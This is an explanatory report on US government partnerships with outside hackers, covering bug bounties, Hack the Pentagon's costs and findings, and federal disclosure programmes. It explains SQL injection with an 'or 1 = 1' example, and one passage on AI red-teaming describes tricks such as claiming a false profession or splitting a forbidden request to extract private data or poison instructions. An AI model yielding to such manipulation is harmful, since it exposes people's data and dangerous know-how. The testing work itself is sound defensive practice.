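# What past government partnerships with hackers teach public AI evaluation

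## Why did governments start asking hackers for help?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow. Hackers are people who look for such flaws. Some are criminals, but the hackers whom governments have recruited, also called security researchers, report the flaws they find instead of exploiting them for gain. Since 2016, governments, especially the US government, have paid or invited these outsiders to attack government systems. They have also funded contests between programs that hack without human help and, more recently, asked outsiders to test artificial intelligence (AI) models. Private companies had been paying outsiders to report flaws for two decades before the first US federal agency did so.

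### One flaw, and what can become of it

Suppose a city's housing office runs a web page where tenants type a case number to check on their application. The page pastes whatever they type into a command to a database of everyone's applications, which amounts to "show the record with this case number". The programmer assumed that people would type numbers, but the database can't distinguish the programmer's part of the command from the visitor's. If a visitor types a number followed by "or 1 = 1", the command retrieves every record where the case number matches or where one equals one. Because one always equals one, the page shows every application in the database.

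An outsider can find this flaw without inside knowledge. If they type a stray quotation mark in the box, the page shows a database error instead of "no such case", which suggests that the typed text is reaching the database as part of a command. One more careful test confirms it. The programmer can easily fix the flaw by making the page pass the visitor's text as plain data, but somebody has to tell them about it. Until then, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about.

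Someone who finds a security flaw can keep quiet, sell it, publish it or report it to the software's owner. Charlie Miller, who won the hacking contest Pwn2Own four times, once kept quiet about a flaw in Apple's Safari browser. In *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history by Fisher (2021), Miller recalled that the contest's rules changed a week beforehand, which left Miller with a spare working attack. Miller would not sell it to a criminal and saw no personal gain in telling Apple, so Miller kept it until the next year's contest, where it still worked and won again. Keeping quiet protects nobody if other people are looking too. Pedram Amini, who helped found two early programmes that bought vulnerabilities, told Fisher that three researchers in different parts of the world had sent in the same bug at around the same time.

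Hackers can sell software flaws to legal or illegal buyers. The Zero Day Initiative, one of Amini's programmes, offered $10,000 for details of the flaw behind the first winning Pwn2Own attack in 2007, and it passed such details on to the software's maker. Lucas Adamski, then a security director at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put underground prices at $10,000 to $100,000 or more. He said underground buyers expected a ready-to-use attack and exclusive use of it, so the software's owner would be the last to learn of the flaw.

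Owners often reacted badly when people reported flaws to them. When the organiser of one security conference sent Apple an advance copy of a talk on flaws in its products, Apple's lawyer sent the speaker a cease-and-desist letter. According to *Uprising in the Valley* (Fisher, 2021), three Dutch testers listed 100 Silicon Valley companies, found a vulnerability in every one and tried to report them all, with very little success. Whoever found the housing-office flaw would have had little to gain from reporting it honestly, and would have taken some legal risk by doing so.

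### Hired testers, bounties and open doors

An owner who wants to find flaws in a system can pay for a penetration test, in which a chosen team attacks agreed systems for an agreed period and is paid whether or not it gets in. Government auditors used the same method themselves rather than hiring a firm. *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), a transcript published by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, describes how the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, attacked the State Department's unclassified networks. Its testers acted as an outsider who knew nothing about the department's computers and as a mid-level employee exceeding their privileges. Without the department noticing, they entered through dial-in modems without any password, gained administrator rights on several systems and could have read, altered or deleted data.

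In a bug bounty, a system's owner invites many outsiders to look for vulnerabilities and pays only for valid ones that nobody has reported before. The owner publishes a scope, which lists the systems testers may examine and the methods they may use. Someone then has to triage the reports by sorting them into valid, duplicate, out of scope and false, and ranking the valid ones by severity. Many owners leave part of this work to intermediaries such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes as companies that make money by connecting researchers with clients.

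The Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon & Bug Bounty 101* (2022) defines bounties as "crowdsourced penetration tests". The method is the same, but bounty hunters carry more of the risk. A hunter who finds nothing, or finds something a day after a rival, is paid nothing, while a hired tester earns a fee either way. In *Bounty Everything*, a study based on interviews with hackers, Ellis and Stevens call this piecework and argue that it denies hunters the job security and access that a company's own security staff have.

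In return, the owner gets a large number of vulnerability reports. Facebook ran a different penetration test every week for a year and collected about 80 vulnerabilities from the 52 tests. The company then opened a bounty on a Friday, timed for the hacker convention DEF CON, and had some 300 confirmed vulnerabilities by Monday morning. Alex Rice, who ran the effort at Facebook and later co-founded HackerOne, gave these figures to Fisher about a decade afterwards. Rice had a business interest in the comparison, and a raw count does not show how many of the 300 were serious. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that the hired teams had missed many vulnerabilities.

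A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) is the simplest arrangement. The owner of a system publicly explains how to report a flaw and what testing is permitted, and anyone can make a report at any time, usually without being paid. The main benefit to the finder is the safe harbour, a promise not to sue, prosecute or suspend someone who tests in good faith within the stated rules. A VDP would help someone who stumbles on the housing-office flaw a month after a bounty has closed, or whose discovery affects a website the bounty didn't list.

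AI red-teaming applies the practice to AI models and products. Testers deliberately try to make them behave in ways the developer or users would not accept. A tester might claim a false profession or split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces to get a chatbot to reveal someone's private details or explain how to make a poison. The tester then records the exact words that worked, so that the developer can reproduce the failure and try to prevent it. Developers can hire specialists to do this, pay strangers for each failure they find, or accept unpaid reports. Public AI evaluation is testing of this kind that a government sponsors or that is open to people outside the developer.

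### From a Senate hearing to a government bounty

On May 19, 1998, seven members of a Boston-area hacker group called the L0pht testified before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs under names such as Mudge, Kingpin and Space Rogue. According to Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025), newspaper and magazine coverage had made the group known in Washington, and some people working behind the scenes told lawmakers it might be worth talking to. Congress had already held hearings on particular computer problems, but the National Security Archive's *Cybersecurity* (2019) counts this as the first on the broader problem.

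The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, asked whether the seven could make the Internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge answered that one of them could do it alone. The attack would use weaknesses in old protocols to cut the large carriers off from one another, so that AT&T's network could no longer reach MCI's, and people would need a few days to work out what was happening. Carriers could defend against it by inspecting passing traffic, but this would slow each packet by about a millisecond, and no carrier wanted to be the first to do it because they competed on speed.

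Nobody demonstrated the attack, and CBS News reported that security experts thought the group's claims about satellites, power grids and the president's movements might be exaggerated. The GAO's findings, which the committee released that same morning, are stronger evidence. Besides the State Department break-in, the auditors found that the Federal Aviation Administration had analysed the risks to only 3 of its 90 operational air traffic control systems.

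The L0pht's explanation of why flaws persisted has held up better than its boast that it could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Insecure software was cheaper to make, buyers could not inspect it, and the law did not hold sellers liable when it failed. Mudge testified that companies often did not fix a flaw until the group publicized it. He conceded that publication was "double-edged" because it taught attackers as well as users, but a system administrator who knew of a flaw could at least disconnect the machine or protect it some other way.

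Government was a difficult partner too. In their day jobs, members of the group had supplied much of the material for a Defense Department investigation of attacks that knock networks offline. The department promptly classified the results, although most of the material was already public. Thompson asked what a foreign state could do if it hired people like them. "We would be in trouble," Space Rogue replied. Mudge hoped that the hearing would begin a lasting dialogue between government and hackers, and the senators were warm. John Glenn called the witnesses "white hats". But the hearing set up no way to continue the dialogue, and a hacker who found a hole in a federal website the next day had no more right to test it, and no better place to report it, than before.

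Companies invited outsiders to report security flaws before governments did. On October 10, 1995, Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser, offering $1,000 for a severe security flaw and merchandise for lesser ones. A spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, that the company wanted to harness the intelligence of everyone on the Internet. Netscape alone decided what counted as severe. On a mailing list, the pseudonymous critic Alice de 'nonymous (1995), in *Bugs Bounty??*, pointed out that the rules also made every entry Netscape's property and did not guarantee an answer to questions. The critic also calculated that the 50 mugs set aside as prizes cost about as much as one Netscape share. The jokes had a serious point, because people who respond to a bounty must do the work first and then trust the owner to judge what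 it was worth.

Few companies followed until Mozilla (2004) offered $500 for each critical security bug. The reasoning, as Adamski explained it to Fisher, was that a system is as strong as the number of capable, motivated people who have tried to break it, and an organisation can hire only so many of them. Google opened a bounty for its Chromium browser in 2010 and Facebook followed. Microsoft held out longer. One of its executives had said publicly in 2008 that the company would never pay for vulnerability information, and Katie Moussouris, a security strategist there, had to work against that statement internally before Microsoft started its own bounties.

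By 2012 other firms were curious but hesitant. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, asked corporate customers why they did not invite anyone on the Internet to test their systems. They told him that they were not sure they trusted hackers, could not manage a conversation with the entire Internet, might not be able to fix everything that turned up, and did not know how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. Ellis built Bugcrowd to address these concerns, and HackerOne grew by addressing similar ones. This mattered for government because an agency could now hire a company that already knew hackers to sort their reports and pay them.

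Persuading the Pentagon to work with hackers took years of personal contact. A Defense Department official happened to attend a guest lecture by Moussouris, who had moved to HackerOne, and invited her to brief colleagues. She later showed two of the department's policy staff, Lisa Wiswell and Charley Snyder, around the hacker convention ShmooCon. Wiswell already knew hackers from her years at DARPA, the department's research agency, and went to more conferences to persuade them that the department was serious, as participants recalled in *Drive It Like You Stole It* (Fisher, 2021). Resistance inside the department was strong. Alex Romero, who was responsible for security at its media arm, had asked its lawyers about a bounty months earlier, and they told him it was a "horrible idea". Romero said that even after approval, some superiors wanted the office to take part but did not much mind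 whether the experiment succeeded.

In November 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Defense Digital Service, a small team of engineers, and his approval helped its bounty proposal overcome this resistance. A bounty also met the lawyers' objection, because it gives hackers written permission for acts that would otherwise be crimes. "Hack the Pentagon", announced on March 2, 2016, was a more cautious version of companies' bounty programs. Participants had to register and pass a background check, and they could test only selected public websites, well away from critical systems.

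*DoD Invites Vetted Specialists to 'Hack' the Pentagon* (Pellerin, 2016) quotes a senior official giving the main reason: "We can't hire every great 'white hat' hacker to come in and help us." The department was also spending billions of dollars a year on information security without having tried a method that large technology firms relied on. These are the sponsor's own reasons, but the pilot gave them some support. The hackers found flaws that earlier penetration tests had missed, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. Romero's team had run extra tests beforehand to avoid embarrassment. "We thought we were pretty good, but it turns out we weren't," Romero told Fisher.

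Planning the bounty also revealed that the department had no lawful way to receive a report if a participant noticed a flaw in a system outside the scope. HackerOne therefore added a disclosure programme to its proposal at the last moment, and this became a permanent policy for the whole department. The table lists these bounty and disclosure programmes by date.

| Date | Programme | Who could take part | What they could earn |
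|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | Netscape Bugs Bounty | Users of the Navigator 2.0 test version | $1,000 for a severe security flaw, merchandise for others |
| August 2004 | Mozilla Security Bug Bounty | Any user | $500 for a critical flaw |
| 2010 | Google's Chromium bounty | Outside researchers | Cash, with rates that rose over time |
| April 18 to May 12, 2016 | Hack the Pentagon pilot | Registered and vetted hackers | Cash for each qualifying flaw |
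| From 2016 | Defense Department VDP | Anyone who finds a flaw | Legal protection for good-faith reports |
| 2016 to October 2022 | Hack the Pentagon, more than 40 bounties in all | Researchers working through approved vendors | Bounties under each event's rules |

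## What did Hack the Pentagon find, and what did it cost?

The Hack the Pentagon pilot ran for 24 days in the spring of 2016, cost $150,000 and led the Defense Department to fix 138 vulnerabilities. Defense Secretary Ash Carter said that an ordinary audit would have cost more than $1 million. Official documents agree on the pilot's main figures, but the department did not explain how it reached the audit estimate.

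### How the pilot worked

The Defense Digital Service won approval for the bounty in January 2016 and signed a contract with HackerOne in March. Lisa Wiswell, who managed the programme, told Fisher that she drafted a memo for Carter to sign so she could show reluctant offices his order. The Defense Media Activity, the department's media arm, ran the websites that the hackers would attack, but many other offices owned parts of the network. Alex Romero, the media arm's head of security, said getting them all to agree was one of the hardest parts.

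According to the U.S. Digital Service, the team also worked with the department's lawyers to settle how to pay bounties, how to check backgrounds and whether government employees could collect a reward. Participants had to be US persons and could not be on the Treasury's list of sanctioned people. Hackers faced a criminal background check only after they submitted a qualifying report, and they could refuse it if they gave up the bounty. Gizmodo, a technology news site, pointed out that a former convict could therefore report a serious flaw but probably could not get paid for it.

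Hack the Pentagon covered five public websites, which were defense.gov, dodlive.mil, dvidshub.net, myafn.net and dimoc.mil. The department tested the sites itself before opening them to outside hackers, as Katie Moussouris of HackerOne had advised. Romero's office had already run tests, and Wiswell began recruiting the military's cyber commands to run more.

Once the bounty opened on April 18, HackerOne received and triaged the reports. A repair team stood by to fix valid flaws as they came in, since someone outside the department now knew about each one. The Defense Digital Service held a daily call with all the offices involved. It had also agreed in advance on an escalation process, in case someone went out of scope and the department had to defend itself immediately.

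Some hackers did test the limits. Moussouris told Fisher that disagreements arose when a researcher obtained a password or login token. Researchers were asked to describe a flaw's impact, and they might reasonably feel unable to do so without using the token to move deeper into the network, which the rules usually forbid. In a few cases, Moussouris and others had to calm people inside the department and persuade the researcher to stop, explaining that going further would not earn more money. Wiswell wrote afterwards that "precisely zero" registered hackers had intentionally done anything malicious, as reported in Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites*. These accounts can both be true, because the difficult cases came from well-meaning people who read the rules differently. Resolving those cases took someone whom hackers trusted.

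### From 1,189 reports to 138 vulnerabilities

The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) lists 1,410 participants, recruited with HackerOne's help, and 1,189 reports, of which the department accepted 138 (11.6%) as valid and unique. Wiswell counted 252 people who submitted at least one report, so more than four in five of those who registered submitted none.

The remaining 1,051 reports earned no reward. Many were duplicates, according to Federal News Network, which covers the US government, but the department did not say how many were duplicates rather than false or out of scope. Without those counts, outsiders cannot use the overlap between reports to estimate how many flaws remain on the Pentagon's websites. Suppose two people search a website independently and each finds 20 flaws, 10 of which are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's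 flaws, so a reasonable guess is that the second person found half of all the flaws on the site, which would put the total at 40. Together they found 30, so about 10 remain. This estimate is usually too low, because some flaws are so easy that everyone finds them, but it is still useful.

Jesse Clark, a software developer in North Dakota, submitted 15 reports, of which 10 were duplicates, according to Archer News' *Hack the Pentagon turns into $71,200 for white hat hackers*. Clark said low-impact vulnerabilities were easy to find, as on almost any website, but he found nothing high-risk. If his experience was typical, the crowd had searched thoroughly for easy flaws. We can infer little from his results about how many hard ones the hackers missed.

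Other participants also described ordinary flaws. The most common type was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted website to run the attacker's code. David Dworken, an 18-year-old participant, told Federal News Network that one such flaw made it possible to create a link that displayed any content as though it came from defense.gov. An attacker could send the link to the people who maintained the site and take over their accounts. The most severe flaw was a SQL injection, the same kind of mistake as in the housing office's web page. According to HackerOne's *What Was It Like To Hack the Pentagon?*, it earned $3,500, the highest single bounty.

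About half of the $150,000 went to the hackers and the rest to administration, including HackerOne's contract. The total cost was about $1,090 for each of the 138 valid flaws.

Published accounts disagree on several smaller points:

- **First report.** The department and HackerOne both put it 13 minutes after the start, while Federal News Network reported seven. The official figure has more support, and nothing important depends on the difference. Nearly 200 reports arrived within six hours.
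- **Total bounties.** Archer News reported $71,200, and HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon* page gives $75,000, which may be a rounded figure.
- **Largest payment.** Several accounts describe payments of $100 to $15,000. The $15,000 was one hacker's total for the whole pilot, about a fifth of all the bounty money.
- **Hackers paid.** HackerOne counted 58, and Dark Reading, citing Wiswell's post, reported 117. The average bounty was $588, which implies about 121 separate payments out of $71,200. Perhaps 58 people received about 117 payments between them, and someone mistook payments for people. Neither organisation has explained the gap.
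- **Repairs.** HackerOne's Alex Rice told Dark Reading that the department fixed most flaws within two days and all of them before the pilot ended on May 12. Carter announced on June 17 that the department had now fixed every one, and Federal News Network reported that it had only just finished. The later date is more believable, because Carter's department did the repairs and had no reason to make itself look slower.

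### Would an audit have cost $1 million?

Carter said in a statement, republished by Harvard's Belfer Center, that hiring an outside firm for a security audit and vulnerability assessment, "which is what we usually do", would have cost more than $1 million. The U.S. Digital Service repeated the estimate and added that an audit might still not have covered as much. Neither cited a firm's price quote or the price of an earlier audit. No firm audited the five websites at the same time as the hackers, so there are no audit results to compare with theirs.

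The pilot's contract cost $150,000, less than a sixth of $1 million, so Carter could have overstated the price of an audit several times over and the bounty would still have been the cheaper contract. But that figure apparently left out the salaries of the lawyers, the people on the daily calls and the repair team, as well as the military units' work beforehand. An audit would have required some of this work too, particularly the repairs. Nobody has published how much staff time either method takes.

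An auditor normally follows a plan and reports which parts of a system they examined, including those where they found nothing wrong, while bounty hunters look wherever they expect to find a flaw that earns a bounty. After the pilot, the department knew about 138 flaws, but it could not tell from the reports whether a page with no reported flaws was secure or had not been examined.

Cost per flaw is also a poor measure because it counts a minor flaw on a news page the same as a hole that exposes a database. The department did not publish the number of flaws at each level of severity, but the payments give a rough idea, since bounties normally rise with severity. An average payment of $588, against a maximum of $3,500, suggests that most of the flaws were fairly minor, which fits what Clark, Dworken and another participant, Craig Arendt, told reporters. A more expensive audit that found fewer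 flaws could have been worth more than the bounty if those flaws were more serious.

Prices also rose after the pilot, presumably in part because later bounties covered larger or more complicated systems. The Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon For DoD Partners* (2022), a guide for offices that wanted to run their own bounty, told them to expect to pay $250,000 to $800,000. At the top of that range, an office would save only $200,000 compared with Carter's $1 million audit.

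The best evidence for the bounty is still that earlier penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws. Romero, who admitted this, wanted the pilot to succeed, but the admission is more credible because it was awkward for a head of security to make.

The pilot showed that a bounty found more than a hundred further real flaws, at a moderate price, on public websites that professionals had already tested. Carter likewise described the bounty as a complement to the department's own experts. The pilot doesn't show that hackers working for bounties are better than hired testers, because a second search tends to find things the first one missed, and the hackers had no chance to find flaws that earlier testers had already caught. To compare the methods fairly, the department would have had to give both groups the same untested system and rank their findings by severity.

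### Who did the work, and who got paid

HackerOne did much of what the department could not easily do itself. It already had a good reputation among hackers. It could quickly hire a firm to run background checks and could pay teenagers and hobbyists without a government contract for each. The department estimated that sorting the reports and removing duplicates would normally take hundreds of hours. Using an outside company also reassured hackers who feared that the department wanted their names for a database.

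The department kept this arrangement. Its Defense Digital Service tells researchers on the *Hack the Pentagon* page that it does not work with them directly and that they should sign up with a vendor such as Bugcrowd, HackerOne or Synack. But an intermediary does not remove all the work. *The platformization of cybersecurity* argues that bounty platforms generate "articulation work", the coordination that people must do to make an arrangement function. In the pilot this included the daily calls and Moussouris's conversations with overeager researchers. HackerOne, the source of many of the most flattering details, also had a commercial stake in how the pilot looked. Rice told Dark Reading that the company would "almost certainly" bid for the contracts that followed.

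The hackers who earned a bounty ranged in age from 14 to 53, and participants came from 44 states. HackerOne's chief executive, Mårten Mickos, described the company's hackers in general as full-time security professionals, software engineers, students and hobbyists. Either 4% or 8% of those who registered for the pilot were paid, depending on which count is right.

Clark earned $3,000 for five flaws and nothing for the ten duplicates. A duplicate may take as long to find as a flaw that pays, and a hunter can't tell beforehand whether someone else has already reported it. The cost per flaw was low partly because the department did not pay for this work. Nobody recorded how long the hackers worked. If each of the 1,189 reports took four hours, for example, the $71,200 in bounties would come to about $15 an hour, not counting the time of everyone who searched and found nothing.

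This is the central complaint of Ellis and Stevens, who drew on more than 40 interviews, according to an event notice from Columbia University's Saltzman Institute. They found that hunters doing piecework also face very different conditions for getting paid at each company. They also argue that badly designed bounties can make security worse in the long run, because a company that can cheaply buy reports from insecure workers has less reason to write software carefully and can keep releasing unfinished products and patching them later.

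The Defense Digital Service recognised part of the problem. In its 2022 guide, it warned offices not to exploit the rule against paying for duplicate and invalid reports, because an office known for not paying will struggle to attract good researchers. Concern for reputation gives researchers some protection, but only if they hear about bad treatment and can work on other programs instead.

Defenders of the pilot can reply that many people took part for reasons other than money. Clark wanted "bragging rights" and was surprised to get a contribution towards a house. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The technologist convincing the Pentagon to love hackers*, Wiswell recalled that minutes after news broke of the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, hackers began calling to ask her to find a legal way for them to help. Mickos wrote that the wave of patriotism had surprised even HackerOne.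 Nearly 1,200 participants had never used its platform before, so most of them probably weren't relying on it for a living.

Surveys of regular bounty hunters show more mixed motives. In HackerOne's *2022 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, 79% of the hackers surveyed said they hacked to learn and 72% to make money (they could choose more than one answer). HackerOne surveyed its own users, and people who had given up on bounties were unlikely to respond. Independent evidence was long scarce. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) notes that earlier studies mostly used data from the programmes, such as reports and payments, and so overlooked hunters' motives and difficulties.

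The reply works fairly well for the pilot, which was short, because people may give up a few evenings for fun and to be among the first to hack the Pentagon legally. It is weaker for a permanent programme, because a department that runs dozens of bounties needs skilled people to keep coming back. Wanting to help also doesn't make it fair to leave someone unpaid for a flaw they really found.

### Later rounds

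The department soon tried the method on other targets. Hack the Army, which ran from November 30 to December 21, 2016, covered Army recruiting websites. USDS's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017) reports that 371 registered researchers found 118 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that an attacker who combined some of them could have caused a serious breach. Hack the Army found nearly as many flaws as the pilot with about a quarter as many people, although Mickos had written that inviting more hackers means finding more bugs. The websites were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the number of people who sign up is a poor guide to how much they will find.

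Hack the Air Force followed in May and June 2017. One of its top earners was a 17-year-old who submitted 30 vulnerabilities, according to USDS's *Hacking the Pentagon*. SecurityWeek reports that the first round of Hack the Air Force paid over $130,000, the second over $100,000 and the third roughly $130,000.

Public websites were the easy case, and the department acknowledged in its fact sheet that the pilot had tested nothing else. Chris Lynch, who directed the Defense Digital Service, told Federal News Network that it was still working out how to use the method on more sensitive systems. One idea was to recruit former officials and contractors who still held security clearances. The department eventually gave HackerOne a contract for public websites and its rival Synack a separate contract for sensitive internal systems, which only Synack's most carefully vetted researchers could test.

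The first internal round, which ended in February 2017, targeted a system that moves sensitive emails, documents and images between networks, including classified ones. Synack's researchers broke into it "within hours", the Defense Digital Service said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hack the Pentagon exercise finds internal cyber weaknesses*. One participant thought parts of the system were well designed and others quite weak. So outsiders could find serious problems in systems the public never sees, but Synack's contract was worth $4 million over three years, compared with $150,000 for the whole pilot.

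By 2022 the department was also trying bounties that covered all its public systems at once. One of these, Hack U.S., ran from July 4 to July 11. During the event, 267 hackers submitted 648 reports, 349 of them actionable, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD pays out $75K for vulnerabilities discovered by white hat hackers* (2022). More than half of the hackers were new to the department's standing disclosure programme. The hackers earned $75,000 in bounties and $35,000 in bonuses.

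The average payment per report varied widely between rounds, as three examples show:

| Round | Valid or actionable reports | Paid to hackers | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2016 | 138 | $71,200 | $516 |
| Second Hack the Army | 146 | Over $275,000 | Over $1,880 |
| Hack U.S., 2022 | 349 | $110,000 | $315 |

Hack U.S.'s payment rules explain much of the low average that makes it look like the best bargain. Only findings of high severity ($500) or critical severity ($1,000) qualified for a bounty, according to SC Magazine's *Defense Department testing paid bug bounty program this week*. Security Magazine's *DoD launches Hack US bug bounty opportunity* adds that the department would pay in order of submission until the $75,000 ran out. Even if every payment was $500, the money could cover only 150 reports, so at least 199 of the 349 actionable reports earned no standard bounty.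 A low average can therefore result from leaving most reports unpaid as well as from finding flaws efficiently.

Experience changed how the department ran its bounties. The 2022 guide describes a 12-week cycle, with four weeks each for preparation, hacking and repair. It recommends letting researchers attack the live system where possible, because owners who offered a copy had ended up paying for flaws that existed only in the copy. A copy can also lack flaws that the real system has. The guide's criteria for choosing an office are enough technical staff to fix what the hackers find and leaders who won't worry that the results will make them look bad. This is sensible advice, but it means the published successes come from offices that were ready for a bounty, so an agency with no one to make repairs shouldn't expect the same results.

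In December 2023 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the Defense Digital Service, started a continuous bounty with Bugcrowd to replace separate events lasting a few weeks. The CDAO said this would help it respond to widespread vulnerabilities across all the Defense Department's public systems in less than 72 hours. In part of the annual defence act, *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*, the U.S. Congress also told the CDAO to develop a bounty for the general-purpose AI models that the department was adopting, if money was available.

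Almost all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, which built Hack the Pentagon, resigned in 2025 under pressure from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and the unit was due to close by May, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*. The CDAO was to take over many of its duties, but DefenseScoop reported that senior leaders and technical staff were leaving that office too, and that its future was uncertain. An undated Defense Digital Service page still calls Hack the Pentagon the unit's flagship bounty programme. The Pentagon appears to have publicly announced neither a new round nor a formal end to the programme in 2026.

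## Did agencies keep listening to outside researchers and fix what they reported?

US agencies have kept listening to outside researchers but have been less reliable at fixing the flaws they report. The Defense Department has accepted reports from anyone since November 2016, and a 2020 directive told other federal agencies to open similar channels. But auditors retested 71 flaws that the Commerce Department had marked as fixed and could still reproduce 14. AI tools have since made reports much easier to produce, while the agency that oversees these channels has lost about a third of its staff.

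### How a permanent channel works

An office can prepare for a bounty that lasts a few weeks, as the Pentagon did for its pilot, but a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) has no end date. A report may arrive on any day about any system in scope, including one whose programmers left years ago, so the office needs people who can respond all year. A VDP also lets the office learn of flaws introduced after the last bounty closed. Without payment, though, researchers have little reason to search a dull website thoroughly.

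Suppose a bureau of the Commerce Department ran the housing page whose database anyone could read. *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025), by the department's independent internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), shows what would happen to a report about it. The researcher would first check that the policy listed the page, because testing an unlisted page could bring legal trouble. They would then submit the page's address and the steps to reproduce the flaw, such as typing a stray quotation mark into the case-number box.

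The department hires a contractor to triage reports. The contractor rejects any report it can't confirm and tells the researcher. When it confirms a flaw, it notifies the bureau that runs the page. The bureau then has 15 days to repair a flaw of critical impact, 30 days for high impact and 60 for medium. The housing flaw would probably count as high impact, since it gives strangers access to data.

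After the bureau's programmers change the page, the contractor repeats the researcher's steps. If the attack still works, the bureau has to try again. If it fails, the contractor closes the report and tells the researcher. The department asks researchers to give it time to repair a flaw before they publish it. Publication can warn others who made the same mistake, and in an unpaid programme the credit may be the researcher's only reward.

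### The Defense Department's programme

After the 2016 pilot, the Department of Defense promised a channel that anyone could use to report vulnerabilities "without fear of prosecution". The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs it. The policy at first covered only public websites. In January 2021 the department extended it to all publicly accessible information systems, according to DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program (VDP)* page.

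Staff needed better tools to handle the volume, so in the summer of 2018 they began using a system that tracks each report and automates some of the processing, according to DC3's announcement of its 50,000th report. The total had reached 58,436 by the time DC3 published its annual report for 2025, or about 18 a day since the program launched. The annual report calls these "vulnerabilities", but the earlier milestone counted reports, so the total almost certainly includes invalid reports.

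The department also extended the idea to its suppliers. In April 2024, after a 12-month pilot with HackerOne, it launched a free, voluntary programme for defence contractors (Friedman, 2024, *Pentagon formally launches vulnerability disclosure program for defense companies*). Each company chooses which of its public web systems to include. Researchers look for flaws in them, and the programme's staff confirm each flaw and later check the repair. DC3 runs the programme jointly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), and their *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026) promises companies that no data will leave the programme. That promise probably makes companies more willing to join, but firms that neglect their security are the least likely to volunteer.

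The disclosure programme is still running, but the Defense Digital Service, the team that ran the bounties, has closed. When it closed, the department gave Hack the Pentagon to DC3's disclosure office. DC3 has requested funding to run it in fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027.

### A directive for the other agencies

On September 2, 2020, the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which requires each agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP). The policy must name the systems that researchers may test and the kinds of testing allowed, explain how to send a report and what communication to expect, promise not to take legal action, and list changes to the policy. An agency could start with a few systems but had to include all its systems on the internet within two years.

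CISA opened a shared reporting platform in July 2021 so that agencies did not each have to build their own. The platform calculates the figures that agencies must report to CISA under the directive. These include the number of valid reports still open, their median age and the time taken to first reply to a researcher (CISA, 2024). They are better measures than a count of reports because they show how long agencies leave known flaws unrepaired.

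CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023) covers the platform's first year and a half. By the end of 2022, the platform served 40 agency programmes and had received 4,091 unique submissions, of which 1,330 (about a third) were valid, according to SC Media's *CISA public researchers tipped feds to 1300 valid vulnerabilities last year*. Agencies had fixed 1,119 of the valid flaws, or 84%, in an average of 38 days. That average presumably leaves out the other 211, which had not yet been fixed.

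In 2023 the platform received 7,058 submissions and confirmed 1,094 flaws, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA Remediates 870 Vulnerabilities in 2023* (2024). Staff therefore had to read about six reports for each real flaw. The valid share, about 16%, was apparently half what it had been. Some of the fall may come from how CISA counted, because the earlier total was of "unique" submissions and may have left out duplicates. If the fall is real, it began before AI-written reports became a common complaint.

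### What auditors found when they checked the repairs

CISA's repair figures depend on agencies judging correctly whether they have fixed a flaw. Commerce OIG tested its department's judgment by trying to reproduce all 71 flaws that researchers had reported and the department had closed. The auditors tried each attack on the page where the researcher had found the flaw and elsewhere on the same site. The department had fully fixed 57 of the flaws (80%). The auditors could still exploit five where the researcher had reported them, although the contractor had checked and approved the repairs. They could exploit the other nine elsewhere on the same site.

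The nine are easy to explain. Programmers who paste visitors' text into database commands on one page of the housing office's site have probably done the same on others. A researcher needs only one example to prove the flaw, and the bureau most affected told the auditors that it deliberately repaired only the places researchers had named. The contractor also checked only those places, and its contract did not make it responsible for the rest of the site. An attacker who learned of the first flaw would then try the neighbouring pages.

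Repairs were also often late. The department had missed about 35% of its deadlines since 2023. One critical flaw stayed open for 62 days, about four times the limit. The auditors concluded that the department did not put the worst flaws first, because in 2024 it missed the deadline for 3 of 5 critical and high-impact flaws but only 4 of 20 medium ones. This evidence is thin, since five cases are few and serious flaws have shorter deadlines. A 40-day repair would be late for a high-impact flaw but on time for a medium one.

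The department's average repair time fell from 204 days in the second quarter of 2023 to 25 days in the last quarter of 2024. The 25-day average may be too low, because the auditors' data ended in January 2025, when slow repairs from that final quarter may still have been under way.

The auditors also found flaws that outsiders had no permission to look for. The policy listed 64 websites but left out 22 others, along with more than 500 internet addresses that did not belong to a website. Nobody had updated the list since 2022. The auditors found possible vulnerabilities on 18 of the 22 unlisted sites, and vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit at 6 unlisted sites or addresses. The contractor's reporting page also banned automated scanners, which researchers commonly use. Department officials did not know about the ban and removed it when the auditors told them.

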